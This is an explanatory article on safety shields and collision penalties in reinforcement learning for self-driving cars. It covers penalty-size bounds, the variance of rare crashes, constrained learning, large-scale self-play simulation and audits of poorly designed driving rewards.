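# Safety shields and collision penalties in reinforcement learning for self-driving cars

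## What are a safety shield and a collision penalty?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives a score after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Researchers use it for board games, robots and self-driving cars. For driving, the agent usually steers, accelerates and brakes in a simulator, and its score depends on how well it drives.

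An agent that learns to drive through reinforcement learning will try things that cause crashes. A collision penalty is a large negative score that the agent receives when it crashes, so that over many crashes it learns to avoid the actions that led to them. A safety shield is a mechanism outside the agent's learned behaviour that checks each action before the car carries it out and stops the unsafe ones. With only a penalty, the agent can still take those unsafe actions.

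### Learning to follow another car

Car-following is about the simplest driving task in which both methods matter. The agent stays in one lane behind one car and decides only how hard to accelerate or brake. In *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to follow traffic through a junction with lights, and their set-up contains all the standard parts.

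Every 0.04 seconds the agent receives the *state*, a description of its situation that consists of its own speed, the difference between its speed and the leader's, the gap between the two cars, the distance to the stop line and the colour of the light. It responds with an *action*, an acceleration between −4 and +2 metres per second squared (m/s²). The simulator then updates the speed and the gap using ordinary mechanics. The leader replays a trajectory that drones recorded in Athens or that a random process generated, so it never reacts to the agent.

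The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome of each step. Kumar and colleagues build it from several terms. One is highest when the gap equals 2 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Others penalise jerky driving, speeding and mistakes at traffic lights. Another applies a penalty when the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, falls below 4 seconds. Each term lies between −1 and +1.

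The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, in this case a small neural network. Training adjusts it to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards in a run with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Kumar and colleagues set it at 0.99, which discounts rewards by 1% per step. At 25 steps a second, a reward four seconds ahead counts for about 37% of its value, and one ten seconds ahead for about 8%.

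To learn which actions lead to high rewards, the agent has to try some that it has no reason yet to prefer. This is called *exploration*, while *exploitation* means taking the best action known so far. In the car-following study, the agent explores by adding random noise to its chosen acceleration. The noise starts with a variance of 3, which is large given that the possible accelerations span only 6 m/s², and shrinks as training goes on.

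Such an agent crashes at first because its network starts with random weights, so the acceleration it picks has no sensible relation to the gap, and the noise alters it further. The time-to-collision term gives some warning, but the network needs many examples before it can use it. Kumar and colleagues note that the agent can collide even with this term, particularly early in training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain more generally in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent learns the consequences of its actions by taking them, and that some of those consequences are harmful.

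### Where each method acts

Without any shield, one pass through the training loop goes like this:

1. The agent observes the state.
2. The policy proposes an action, often with some exploratory noise.
3. The simulator (or a real car) carries the action out.
4. The agent receives a reward and the next state.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy.

A collision penalty changes only the reward in step 4. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the simplest form, in which the safety part of the reward is a negative number if there is a collision and zero otherwise. The designer picks the number by hand. Kumar and colleagues chose −50, which the agent receives only after it has crashed. The crash also ends the episode, which is one training run from start to finish.

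Collision penalties are the default in driving research. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its list of papers with a collision term in the reward has 72 entries, more than for any other term. Newer papers still use collision penalties. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives the penalty only at the time step of the crash, because the simulator then removes the car.

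A collision penalty given only once, at the end of an episode, gives the agent little guidance, so designers often add reward terms that vary at every step. In *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025), the agent drives between two other cars. It receives a constant penalty if it hits either of them, and otherwise a reward that depends on its distance to both.

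A shield intervenes earlier, around step 2, before the car acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put it. In *action masking*, the shield comes before the agent and removes unsafe actions from the agent's options. In *action replacement*, the shield comes after the agent and substitutes a safe action whenever the agent proposes an unsafe one. Both versions need a *safety model*, a simplified description of the car and the traffic that the shield uses to work out what could end in a crash. This calculation can range from a one-line formula to an exhaustive search of possible futures.

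The safety shield comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Könighofer and colleagues connect it to supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s and studies how one controller can disable certain actions of another. They also connect it to a 2015 method for building shields around systems that don't learn. Alshiekh and colleagues then put a shield into the reinforcement learning loop because they wanted the car to obey its safety rules however slowly the agent learned.

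Many driving researchers build something similar without calling it a shield. Kumar and colleagues' "collision avoidance strategy" is a simple form of action replacement. It compares the gap with a minimum safe distance and, if the gap is too short, brakes at the full 4 m/s² whatever the agent has proposed.

### One unsafe acceleration, handled both ways

Suppose the agent is driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), 12 metres behind a car travelling at 6 metres per second, and its policy proposes full acceleration. The situation is invented, but the rules and constants come from the car-following study.

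With only a penalty, the car accelerates. After one step it is travelling at 10.08 metres per second and the gap has shrunk by 16 centimetres, but the cars have not crashed. The time to collision was 3 seconds when the agent chose to accelerate, so the warning term is (3/4)² − 1, or about −0.44. If the car keeps accelerating and the leader holds its speed, they collide about two seconds later, after some 50 steps. The agent then receives a reward of −50 and the episode ends.

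The learning algorithm then has to connect the −50 with what led up to it. It uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that will follow from each action in each state. For the last step before the crash, the estimate moves towards −50, since no rewards follow. For the step before that, it moves towards that step's own reward plus 0.99 times the estimate for the next step. The penalty therefore spreads backwards roughly one step per update, shrinking with each step. By the time it reaches the first acceleration, it contributes about −30 to the estimate. Once the estimate for accelerating in that state falls below the estimate for braking, the policy shifts towards braking.

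This can take many updates and many crashes. The first acceleration did not make the crash inevitable, since braking one step later would still have prevented it. The critic's estimate of that acceleration's value therefore depends on what the policy tends to do next, which keeps changing during training.

With the shield, the check comes before the car moves. The minimum safe distance is the distance the car covers in an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds, plus the difference between the two cars' braking distances:

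10 × 1.5 + (10² − 6²) / (2 × 4) = 15 + 8 = 23 metres

The gap is 12 metres, so the shield discards the acceleration and brakes. In a little under a second, the car has slowed almost to the leader's speed, about 10 metres behind it, and the agent is back in control. The car has not crashed, so the agent does not receive the −50 collision penalty.

Most of those 23 metres allow for the reaction time. A computer that brakes at once would need only 8 metres, and this car had 12. So the shield blocked an acceleration that a quick enough driver could have corrected a moment later. Shields generally block any action that could end in a crash under their assumptions, including many that would not have caused one.

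When the shield overrules the agent, the designer must also decide what the agent should learn from that step. If the agent proposed accelerating and the shield made the car brake instead, the reward is credited to braking, since that is what the car did. For the proposed acceleration, Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. The agent can receive a small negative reward, an *intervention penalty*, which teaches it to stop proposing unsafe actions without needing a crash. Or it can receive the same reward as for braking. It then has no reason to learn that accelerating there was dangerous, which does no harm while the shield is on. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under either option. Könighofer and colleagues prefer to credit only the action that the shield chose, because a carelessly designed shield can otherwise obscure which actions led to which rewards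 and slow learning.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Claims that a method makes a driving agent safe often conflate how often the agent crashes during training, how often it crashes in use, and whether it drives well.

A crash during training wastes a little computing time in a simulator, but on a test track it can destroy a car or kill someone. A collision penalty cannot prevent these crashes, because the agent receives the penalty only by crashing, whereas a shield can prevent them from the first step if its safety model is right.

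A collision penalty usually makes an agent safer after training, when exploration stops, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent that always takes the best action it knows may still take an unsafe one. A shield keeps protecting the agent for as long as engineers leave it in place. An agent that trained entirely behind a shield may have learned very little about danger, and could well drive worse without it than an agent that learned from penalties. When a study reports that its shielded agent had no crashes, that result applies to the agent and the shield together.

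A very small driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues in 2017 shows the difference between a shield and a collision penalty. A simulated car drives clockwise around a block in a square of 480 by 480 pixels, moving 3 pixels per step, and hitting a wall brings a penalty and a restart. Without a shield, the car was still crashing when the simulation ended, but with one it never crashed. This was close to the easiest possible test of a shield, because the walls do not move and there is no other traffic.

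A crash count alone does not show how well a car drives, since a car that never moves never crashes. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026), an agent has to change lanes to join a platoon, a column of automated cars that drive close together. The researchers removed a penalty for risky manoeuvres from the reward and instead added a shield that checked the time to collision both ahead and behind. Across three learning algorithms, the collision rate was zero in every test but one, where it was 0.1%. Between 91.6% and 97.1% of the attempts succeeded, and in nearly all the others the car gave up the lane change. Giving up is far better than crashing, but a car that does it too often is of limited use.

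A designer can use both methods. The car-following agent has a −50 penalty for crashing and a check that brakes when the gap is too short. If the check ran throughout training and never failed, the agent would never receive the penalty, which is there for crashes the check fails to prevent. A shield can also assign negative rewards to risky actions as well as blocking the worst ones, as Könighofer and colleagues suggest.

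*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) pairs a shield with *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping an expected cost, such as crashes per trip, under a limit. The researchers credit the combination with far fewer safety violations during training, but some collisions remained. Their proposed remedies include better settings for the cost limit and for how far ahead the shield predicts.

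## How large must a collision penalty be?

A collision penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent can gain by risking a crash. If it is too small, reckless driving earns more reward than careful driving, and even a perfect learning algorithm will produce a reckless driver. For traffic that behaves predictably, researchers have proved what size of penalty is sufficient, and it can be quite modest. Random traffic is harder because even the best driver crashes occasionally, and the penalty may have to be enormous.

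### A bound for predictable traffic

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derived a sufficient penalty for a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian. If the car is close and fast enough, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. They call such a state irrecoverable. An action is unsafe if it leads to a crash or to an irrecoverable state.

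The derivation assumes only that an unsafe action leads to a crash within H steps, whatever the agent does next. For a car, H is roughly the number of steps it needs to brake to a stop. After the crash, the agent stays in the crash state forever and receives −C at every step.

Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards for an ordinary step, and γ the discount factor. At best, an unsafe action brings H steps of r_max before the crash, and then −C for ever:

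r_max(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) − C(γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …) = [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leaves the agent able to avoid crashing for ever. At worst, it then earns r_min at every step, which adds up to r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action wins even in this comparison if

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Thomas and colleagues prove this condition. It compares the most rewarding unsafe drive with the least rewarding safe one, so a smaller penalty is often enough.

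If rewards range from 0 to 1 and H is 20, the per-step penalty C must exceed about 0.22 when γ is 0.99 and about 7.2 when γ is 0.9. Most driving simulators instead end the episode at the crash and apply the penalty once. A reward of −C at every step forever has a discounted value of −C / (1 − γ) at the moment of the crash, so the equivalent single penalties are about 22 and 72.

The agent chooses the unsafe action up to 20 steps before it receives the collision penalty, and discounting shrinks the penalty over those steps. A penalty 20 steps ahead keeps 82% of its size when γ is 0.99 but only 12% when γ is 0.9, so with the lower γ it must be much larger to have the same effect on the choice. At 0.99, a penalty of 22 is less than a quarter of a perfect driver's return of 100, whereas at 0.9 the penalty has to be seven times as large even though the maximum return is only 10.

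The length of a time step matters for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues' car-following agent acts 25 times a second and brakes at up to 4 m/s², so stopping from 10 m/s takes about 63 steps. With γ at 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, the bound gives a single penalty of about 88. If the same car acted ten times a second, stopping would take 25 steps and a penalty of about 29 would be enough. A penalty copied to a simulator with shorter time steps can therefore be too small, even if the cars and the road are identical.

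Thomas and colleagues also turned the bound into a learning algorithm. It sets C from the rewards seen so far and trains the agent partly on short imagined runs from a learned model of the world, so that some crashes happen only in the model. They tested it on four simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, using imagined runs of ten steps. The agents earned competitive rewards with fewer safety violations than agents trained by several other methods. The proof assumes that the agent plans for the worst of the model's predictions, but in practice this made the agent too cautious to explore, and averaging the predictions worked better.

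### Why designers can rarely compute the smallest penalty

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a deterministic system, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy stays in the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions avoids a crash. These policies also perform the original task as well as any safe policy could. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because a policy that never crashes never incurs it. The proof again assumes a limit on how long an agent can delay a crash once it can no longer avoid one.

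Their formula for a sufficient penalty combines the discount rate and that time limit with two quantities a designer seldom knows. One is the most reward an agent can collect after leaving the safe set. The other is the return of the best safe policy from the worst starting point inside the safe set. Calculating them exactly requires knowing the boundary of the safe set and the best way to drive within it, which is most of the problem the agent was supposed to solve. Thomas and colleagues avoid the second quantity by assuming that the safe policy receives the lowest reward forever, which makes the required penalty larger.

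The required penalty can grow quickly as the delay before failure increases. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls, and then it breaks. They discount rewards to 37% of their value per unit of time. If the fall lasts one unit of time, the penalty for breaking must exceed about 4.4. Their formula gives 39 for a fall of three units and 295 for five.

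The penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward function. In another of their examples, a simulated satellite has to hold a certain orbit. When the satellite was rewarded only for resting at the target position, any penalty above zero was enough. When it was rewarded for being near the target at any speed, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward, because a satellite speeding past the target towards a crash also earned reward. A driving reward for speed has the same defect if it keeps rewarding a car that is already going too fast to stop. The designer could raise the collision penalty, but it may be easier to fix the speed reward.

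These guarantees apply to the optimal policy, which training only approximates. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration or numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They also note that their proof fails when a neural network estimates the values, because a penalty that lowers the estimate for a dangerous state can also lower the estimates for similar safe states. When they wrote, it was an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such an agent.

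### A penalty for uncertain outcomes

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) looks for a sufficient penalty when actions have random results. It defines a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, though that minimum need not be zero.

In the simplest version of their example, which has no randomness, an agent loses 1 point per step. Its goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away, and reaching either ends the episode. If the agent loses only the usual 1 point for entering the unsafe state, it goes there, because reaching the goal would lose it 2 points. The goal is the better choice only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state is above 2 points. A driving agent that loses points for every second on the road can have the same reason to crash early.

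For the general case they define a threshold called the Minmax penalty. The penalty must exceed

(R_max − R_min) × D / K

and must also be worse than the worst ordinary reward. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that do eventually end it. K, the controllability, measures how far the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. To find it, one compares every pair of different policies, takes the starting state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and keeps the smallest of these differences. In the example D is 2 and K is 1, which gives 2 again. If chance halved the influence of the agent's choices, K would be 0.5 and the penalty would have to double, even if trips took no longer.

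The theorem assumes that rewards are not discounted, that an unsafe state ends the episode, and that K is above zero. The last assumption is a problem for driving. Two policies that differ only by a few centimetres in lane position have almost the same chance of crashing, so K is close to zero and the formula gives an extremely large penalty. The diameter is also large if some policies take a long time to finish an episode.

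Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore don't calculate the threshold in practice. Their algorithm tracks the highest and lowest values that the agent's network has estimated and uses the gap between them as the penalty, which can grow as the agent has more accidents. They also tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid where the agent had to avoid lava and a quarter of its moves were replaced with random ones. Large penalties slowed learning, and the agent fell into the lava more often with small ones. This is consistent with the result of Massiani and colleagues, which describes the best policy but not how long the agent takes to find it.

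### When every trip carries some risk

On a real road, a tyre can burst or another driver can swerve across the central line, so no policy has a crash probability of exactly zero. The proof by Thomas and colleagues does not apply in this case, because no action guarantees that the agent can avoid a crash for ever.

In a deterministic world, a penalty above the threshold has no effect on a good driver. In random traffic, even the best driver sometimes incurs the penalty, so each increase can change which policy is best. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in random traffic and suggest an explicit limit on risk instead. Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose minimising the crash probability, which would favour the most timid driving that still completes the trip.

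Suppose a completed overtaking manoeuvre earns 1 point and an abandoned one earns nothing. A bold policy completes the manoeuvre on 95% of trips and crashes ten times in a million trips. A cautious policy completes it on 90% of trips and crashes once in a million. Before penalties, the bold policy earns 0.05 points more per trip, but it has nine more crashes per million trips. The cautious policy therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a crash exceeds 0.05 / 0.000009, or about 5,600 points. If a further tenfold cut in crashes lowered the completion rate to 85%, the penalty would have to exceed about 56,000 points to make that cut worthwhile.

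Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) give a general argument in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Suppose that a trip without an accident earns a total reward between −1 and 1, and a trip with an accident earns −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average reward by pr. An agent that crashes with probability p but otherwise earns 1 will beat one that never crashes but always earns −1, unless pr is more than about 2. To rule out every such trade-off and hold the accident probability to p, the designer needs a penalty far above 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target of one accident in a billion trips, which would require a penalty well over a billion.

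### Why a huge penalty makes learning slow

A reward that is almost always between −1 and 1 but very occasionally minus a million is hard to average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is about pr² when r is at least 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 10⁶:

variance ≈ 10⁻⁶ × (10⁶)² = 10⁶

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 1,000, though nearly every trip has a reward between −1 and 1. When an algorithm averages n trips, the standard error of its estimate is 1,000 / √n. To bring that down to 0.1, it needs

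n = (1,000 / 0.1)² = 10⁸ trips

That is a hundred million trips to judge one fixed policy. With one accident in a billion trips and a penalty of a billion, the same precision would take a hundred billion trips. A learning algorithm also has to work out how a small change to the policy would alter the average, which is even harder.

A smaller penalty would not solve the problem. About 100 accidents occur in 10⁸ trips, and a count of 100 random events has a typical error of 10%. The algorithm's estimate of the expected penalty from accidents is therefore uncertain by 10% whatever the size of the penalty, because changing the penalty scales the estimate and its error equally. The algorithm has too few accidents to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it has to sample 1/p trips on average to get one, where p is the probability of an accident on a trip.

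Many algorithms reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from the actual return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They instead put hard constraints outside the learned policy.

The argument is strongest for algorithms that learn from the total reward of each trip. An agent with a critic can do better, because the critic assigns values to individual states and can generalise from states that led to a crash to similar new ones. The critic also gets plenty of crash examples early in training, when the agent drives badly. But crashes become rarer as the agent improves, so it has the least data about its last few dangerous habits.

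### Making crashes less rare in training

A simulator can present dangerous situations more often than they occur naturally. Suppose a designer fills the training runs with sudden cut-ins and pedestrians stepping out, so that the agent crashes once in 100 trips instead of once in a million. Because crashes are now ten thousand times too common, the algorithm must give each one a ten-thousandth of its normal weight to keep the average correct. A penalty of a million then enters the average as 100. In the ideal case, the standard deviation falls from 1,000 to about 10, and the same precision takes about 10⁴ trips instead of 10⁸.

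The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous and how common they are on the road. Oversampling cut-ins teaches the agent nothing about a hazard the designer didn't think of, which stays as rare in training as it was before.

An algorithm can also pick out informative moments by itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) does this with advantage filtering. Most driving is uneventful, and the critic predicts its outcome accurately, so there is little to learn from it. The filter discards up to 80% of the steps and keeps those where the action turned out clearly better or worse than the critic predicted. This gives each crash more weight in training, but the car still has to crash before the filter can keep that step.

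### Billions of kilometres of self-play

The same researchers, at Apple, also tried the more direct remedy of simulating a huge amount of driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, trains a policy through self-play, in which copies of the policy control all the traffic and learn from encountering each other. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At their price of less than $5 per million kilometres, a run costs less than $8,000.

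Agents gain reward by reaching their goals, staying in the centre of their lane and following its direction. They lose reward by colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating or jerking too hard. Each agent gets its own random weights for these terms and receives them as input, so some drive cautiously while a few are willing to drive against the traffic. Each agent has to cope with all the others without seeing their weights.

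After training, the researchers set every agent's weights to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances and ran the simulation. Agents averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. The researchers give a figure of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, but the comparison is loose because the simulated cars shared the road only with safety-first copies of the same policy and received the positions and speeds of nearby traffic directly, without having to work them out from camera images.

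Tests with other kinds of traffic are more informative. On Waymax, a simulator built on recorded American traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers examined all of them and judged that in five, the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision. On nuPlan, which also uses recorded driving, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they judged that it was at fault in none of them. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of the incidents.

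Training on enough driving overcomes the variance problem, at least in the simulator. At one incident per 3 million kilometres, 1.6 billion kilometres would contain about 530 incidents, enough to measure the rate to within about 4%, and the agents had many more crashes while they were still learning. They needed about 90 million kilometres to learn to merge reliably from several lanes into one, and the full 1.6 billion to learn to make unprotected turns and U-turns around road closures.

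Collision penalties in self-play training can be surprisingly small. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their largest penalty for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second was 2, and the reward for reaching a waypoint was 0.25. Waypoints were about five seconds apart, so a crash at that speed cancelled at most the waypoint rewards from about 40 seconds of driving. For the half of the agents with the heaviest collision penalties, hitting another vehicle also ended the run, so they lost all later rewards.

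A penalty of 2 is far below 1/p, but an agent that can see its surroundings can respond to the risk in each situation. The overall chance of a crash may be one in a million, while pulling out in front of a particular lorry has a 50% chance of causing one. Pulling out then loses 1 point on average from the penalty, as much as four waypoints earn, and waiting loses far less. The penalty must still exceed 1/p to deter small risks that bring a benefit on every trip, such as always driving slightly too fast.

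Sisask and colleagues trained two policies with smaller networks than Gigaflow's and much less driving, 57 and 630 years' worth. On a standard set of CARLA test routes, the policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against Gigaflow's 93. Collisions were not the main reason for the gap. The policy that was better at avoiding other road users did so about as well as Gigaflow, but it often took wrong turns, got stuck or broke traffic rules. It had learned to pass some red lights by swerving into the oncoming lane, where crossing carried no penalty.

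More simulation alone doesn't prepare an agent for drivers unlike itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested agents during training runs of up to 10¹¹ steps, both in traffic of other self-play agents and in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following. Extra training was not enough to close the performance gap between the two settings, with either a simple or a more elaborate reward. The researchers regard Gigaflow's random reward weights as an effective remedy because the weights expose the agent to a wider range of behaviour. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues call such remedies brittle and labour-intensive. They warn that agents trained only with each other can settle on conventions that work among themselves but are incompatible with human drivers, and they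 add a little human driving data. Eugene Vinitsky worked on both this paper and Gigaflow.

Gigaflow's incident rate therefore applies only to traffic in Gigaflow. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about real-world driving until the policy has been transferred to real roads.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the question of how large the penalty should be with one that is easier to answer: how many crashes are acceptable? The designer sets a limit d on the average cost per trip, for instance 0.001 crashes. A common way to find the best policy within that limit is to maximise

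average reward − λ × (average crashes − d)

Here λ is simply a collision penalty, but the algorithm sets it. After each round of training, it measures the crash rate and updates the penalty:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured crashes − d), but never below zero

The penalty rises when the agent crashes more often than the limit allows, which makes the agent drive more cautiously, and falls when it crashes less often, which lets it drive more boldly. With a step size of 10,000, the penalty would rise by 40 if the agent had five crashes per 1,000 trips against a limit of one.

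The limit applies to the average crash rate, so it doesn't restrict when or where crashes happen. Suppose the limit is one crash in 10,000 trips and it rains on 1% of trips. A car that crashes on every hundredth rainy trip and never in dry weather meets the limit exactly. A car whose crashes all happen at one junction could also meet it. Since λ rises only after the crash rate has exceeded the limit, the agent can break the limit many times during training.

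Even with the right penalty, the agent may not settle at the right level of risk. Massiani and colleagues give a minimal example in which the limit allows a risky action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy scores the same, even one that always takes the risk. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the penalty around 10 may therefore alternate between taking the risk too often and too rarely.

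The rarity of crashes is a problem here too, because the algorithm has to measure the crash rate before it can adjust anything. For a limit of one crash in a million trips, measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 10⁸ trips, as before. A designer can instead limit something more frequent, such as following too closely, but then has to decide how much of it corresponds to an acceptable number of crashes.

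In practice, constrained methods have not clearly beaten plain penalties. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalties did better than a well-known constrained algorithm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report the same for their self-estimated penalty, even when the constrained methods had a cost limit of zero. Both comparisons come from researchers who favour penalties, and neither involves cars. The 2025 study of merging from a highway on-ramp combined a cost limit with a shield and still had some collisions. Because it used both, its results don't show how much of the safety improvement came from the limit.

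## What goes wrong when a driving reward relies on a collision penalty?

Designers usually choose the collision penalty by hand, and an audit of published driving rewards found that most of these penalties were far too small. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they had to write to the researchers for details. They could then estimate the total reward for a whole trip in nine of the papers, all published between 2017 and 2020.

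One of their tests compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rather the car stayed parked, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards. This happens when half a trip's progress adds more points than the crash subtracts, or when a parked car loses so many points by waiting that crashing scores higher. Knox and colleagues did not calculate scores for the papers outside their group of ten, but from reading them they expected a similar proportion to fail.

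### How often may the car crash before parking scores higher?

A reward can pass that test and still favour a very dangerous driver, because only some real trips end in a crash. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated each reward's *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked.

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, loses 100 points if it crashes halfway, and earns nothing if it stays parked. A completed trip is worth 10 points and a crashed one 5 − 100 = −95. If a fraction p of trips succeed, driving and parking are worth the same when

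10p − 95(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 95/105, or 9.5 completed trips for every crash. Those trips cover 95 kilometres and the crashed trip adds 5, so the indifference point is one crash per 100 kilometres.

The length of the trip makes no difference. Over many trips, the car's gains and losses cancel out when

kilometres per crash = collision penalty / reward per kilometre

The Gigaflow researchers used the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash as their benchmark. Matching that average would therefore require a penalty of 829,000 points in this example. A penalty that large brings back the variance problem described in the previous section.

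As a much lower standard, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. They multiplied the police-reported rate for that age group by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. Even under the strictest, driving scored higher than parking at up to 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. The estimate is rough, and Knox and colleagues say that one of the nine rewards, which came from a racing game, shouldn't be judged by road standards, but neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

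An indifference point does not predict how often the trained agent will crash, because the agent also chooses between careful and careless driving. Even a small penalty favours careful driving if the extra care sacrifices almost no other reward. The indifference point matters when safer driving means giving up substantial reward, or when a designer uses the total reward to decide whether an agent is good enough to drive at all.

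### Newer rewards under the same test

Nobody appears to have repeated these calculations for newer rewards. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues examined driving rewards term by term but did not calculate indifference points. The only general method it found for validating a driving reward was Knox and colleagues' eight manual checks, which include the two tests above.

Some recent papers describe their rewards in enough detail for a rough calculation. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent up to 100 points per route, in proportion to the distance covered. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. An agent that crashes halfway therefore scores 49, while one that stays parked scores 0, so this reward fails the first test, and no crash rate would make parking the better choice.

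The agent still has a good reason to avoid crashing, because if it crashes halfway, it also loses the 50 points it could have earned on the rest of the route. That deterrent weakens as the car approaches its destination. With 2% of the route left, the agent loses only 3 points by crashing, including the penalty.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 0.75 for each collision, and keeps driving after a collision. An agent that hits one car on every trip but still arrives scores 0.25 per trip, more than it would by staying parked.

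*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. With these terminal rewards alone, staying parked scores better than driving only when more than five trips in eight end with the car hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The method has other reward terms, so this calculation doesn't show how its agent drives.

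### Agents that refuse to drive

A much larger penalty, the obvious remedy, can teach an agent not to move. Suppose an agent early in training crashes every 2 kilometres. If it earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 per crash, it has a net loss of 98 points every 2 kilometres, and it loses nothing by standing still. Standing still is therefore the best policy it has found, but while it does so it gains no experience that would help it drive better.

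The penalty has to be below 2 points for driving to be worthwhile to this beginner, but it has to be 829,000 points to hold an expert to the American average. No single penalty can meet both requirements, which is why Jaeger and colleagues kept theirs small enough not to discourage an agent early in training from setting off.

Other parts of a reward can also make standing still attractive. Delavari and colleagues list a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car also collects. Jaeger and colleagues saw a similar problem with Roach, a popular CARLA agent that earns separate rewards for speed, position and heading. When they retrained it with 1,024 samples in each update instead of 256, it got stuck standing still on many routes while still earning good rewards for position and heading. Its driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor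 that falls with each infraction, dropped from 34 to 2.

Designers often respond by penalizing idleness. In *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking, the agent loses points at every step to keep it from standing still or spinning in circles. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System* (2024) subtracts 0.1 points per step for the same reason. These penalties also raise the crash rate at which driving scores the same as parking. If the parked car in the earlier example lost 10 points for not making its trip, the two would score the same at one crash per 47.5 kilometres instead of one per 100.

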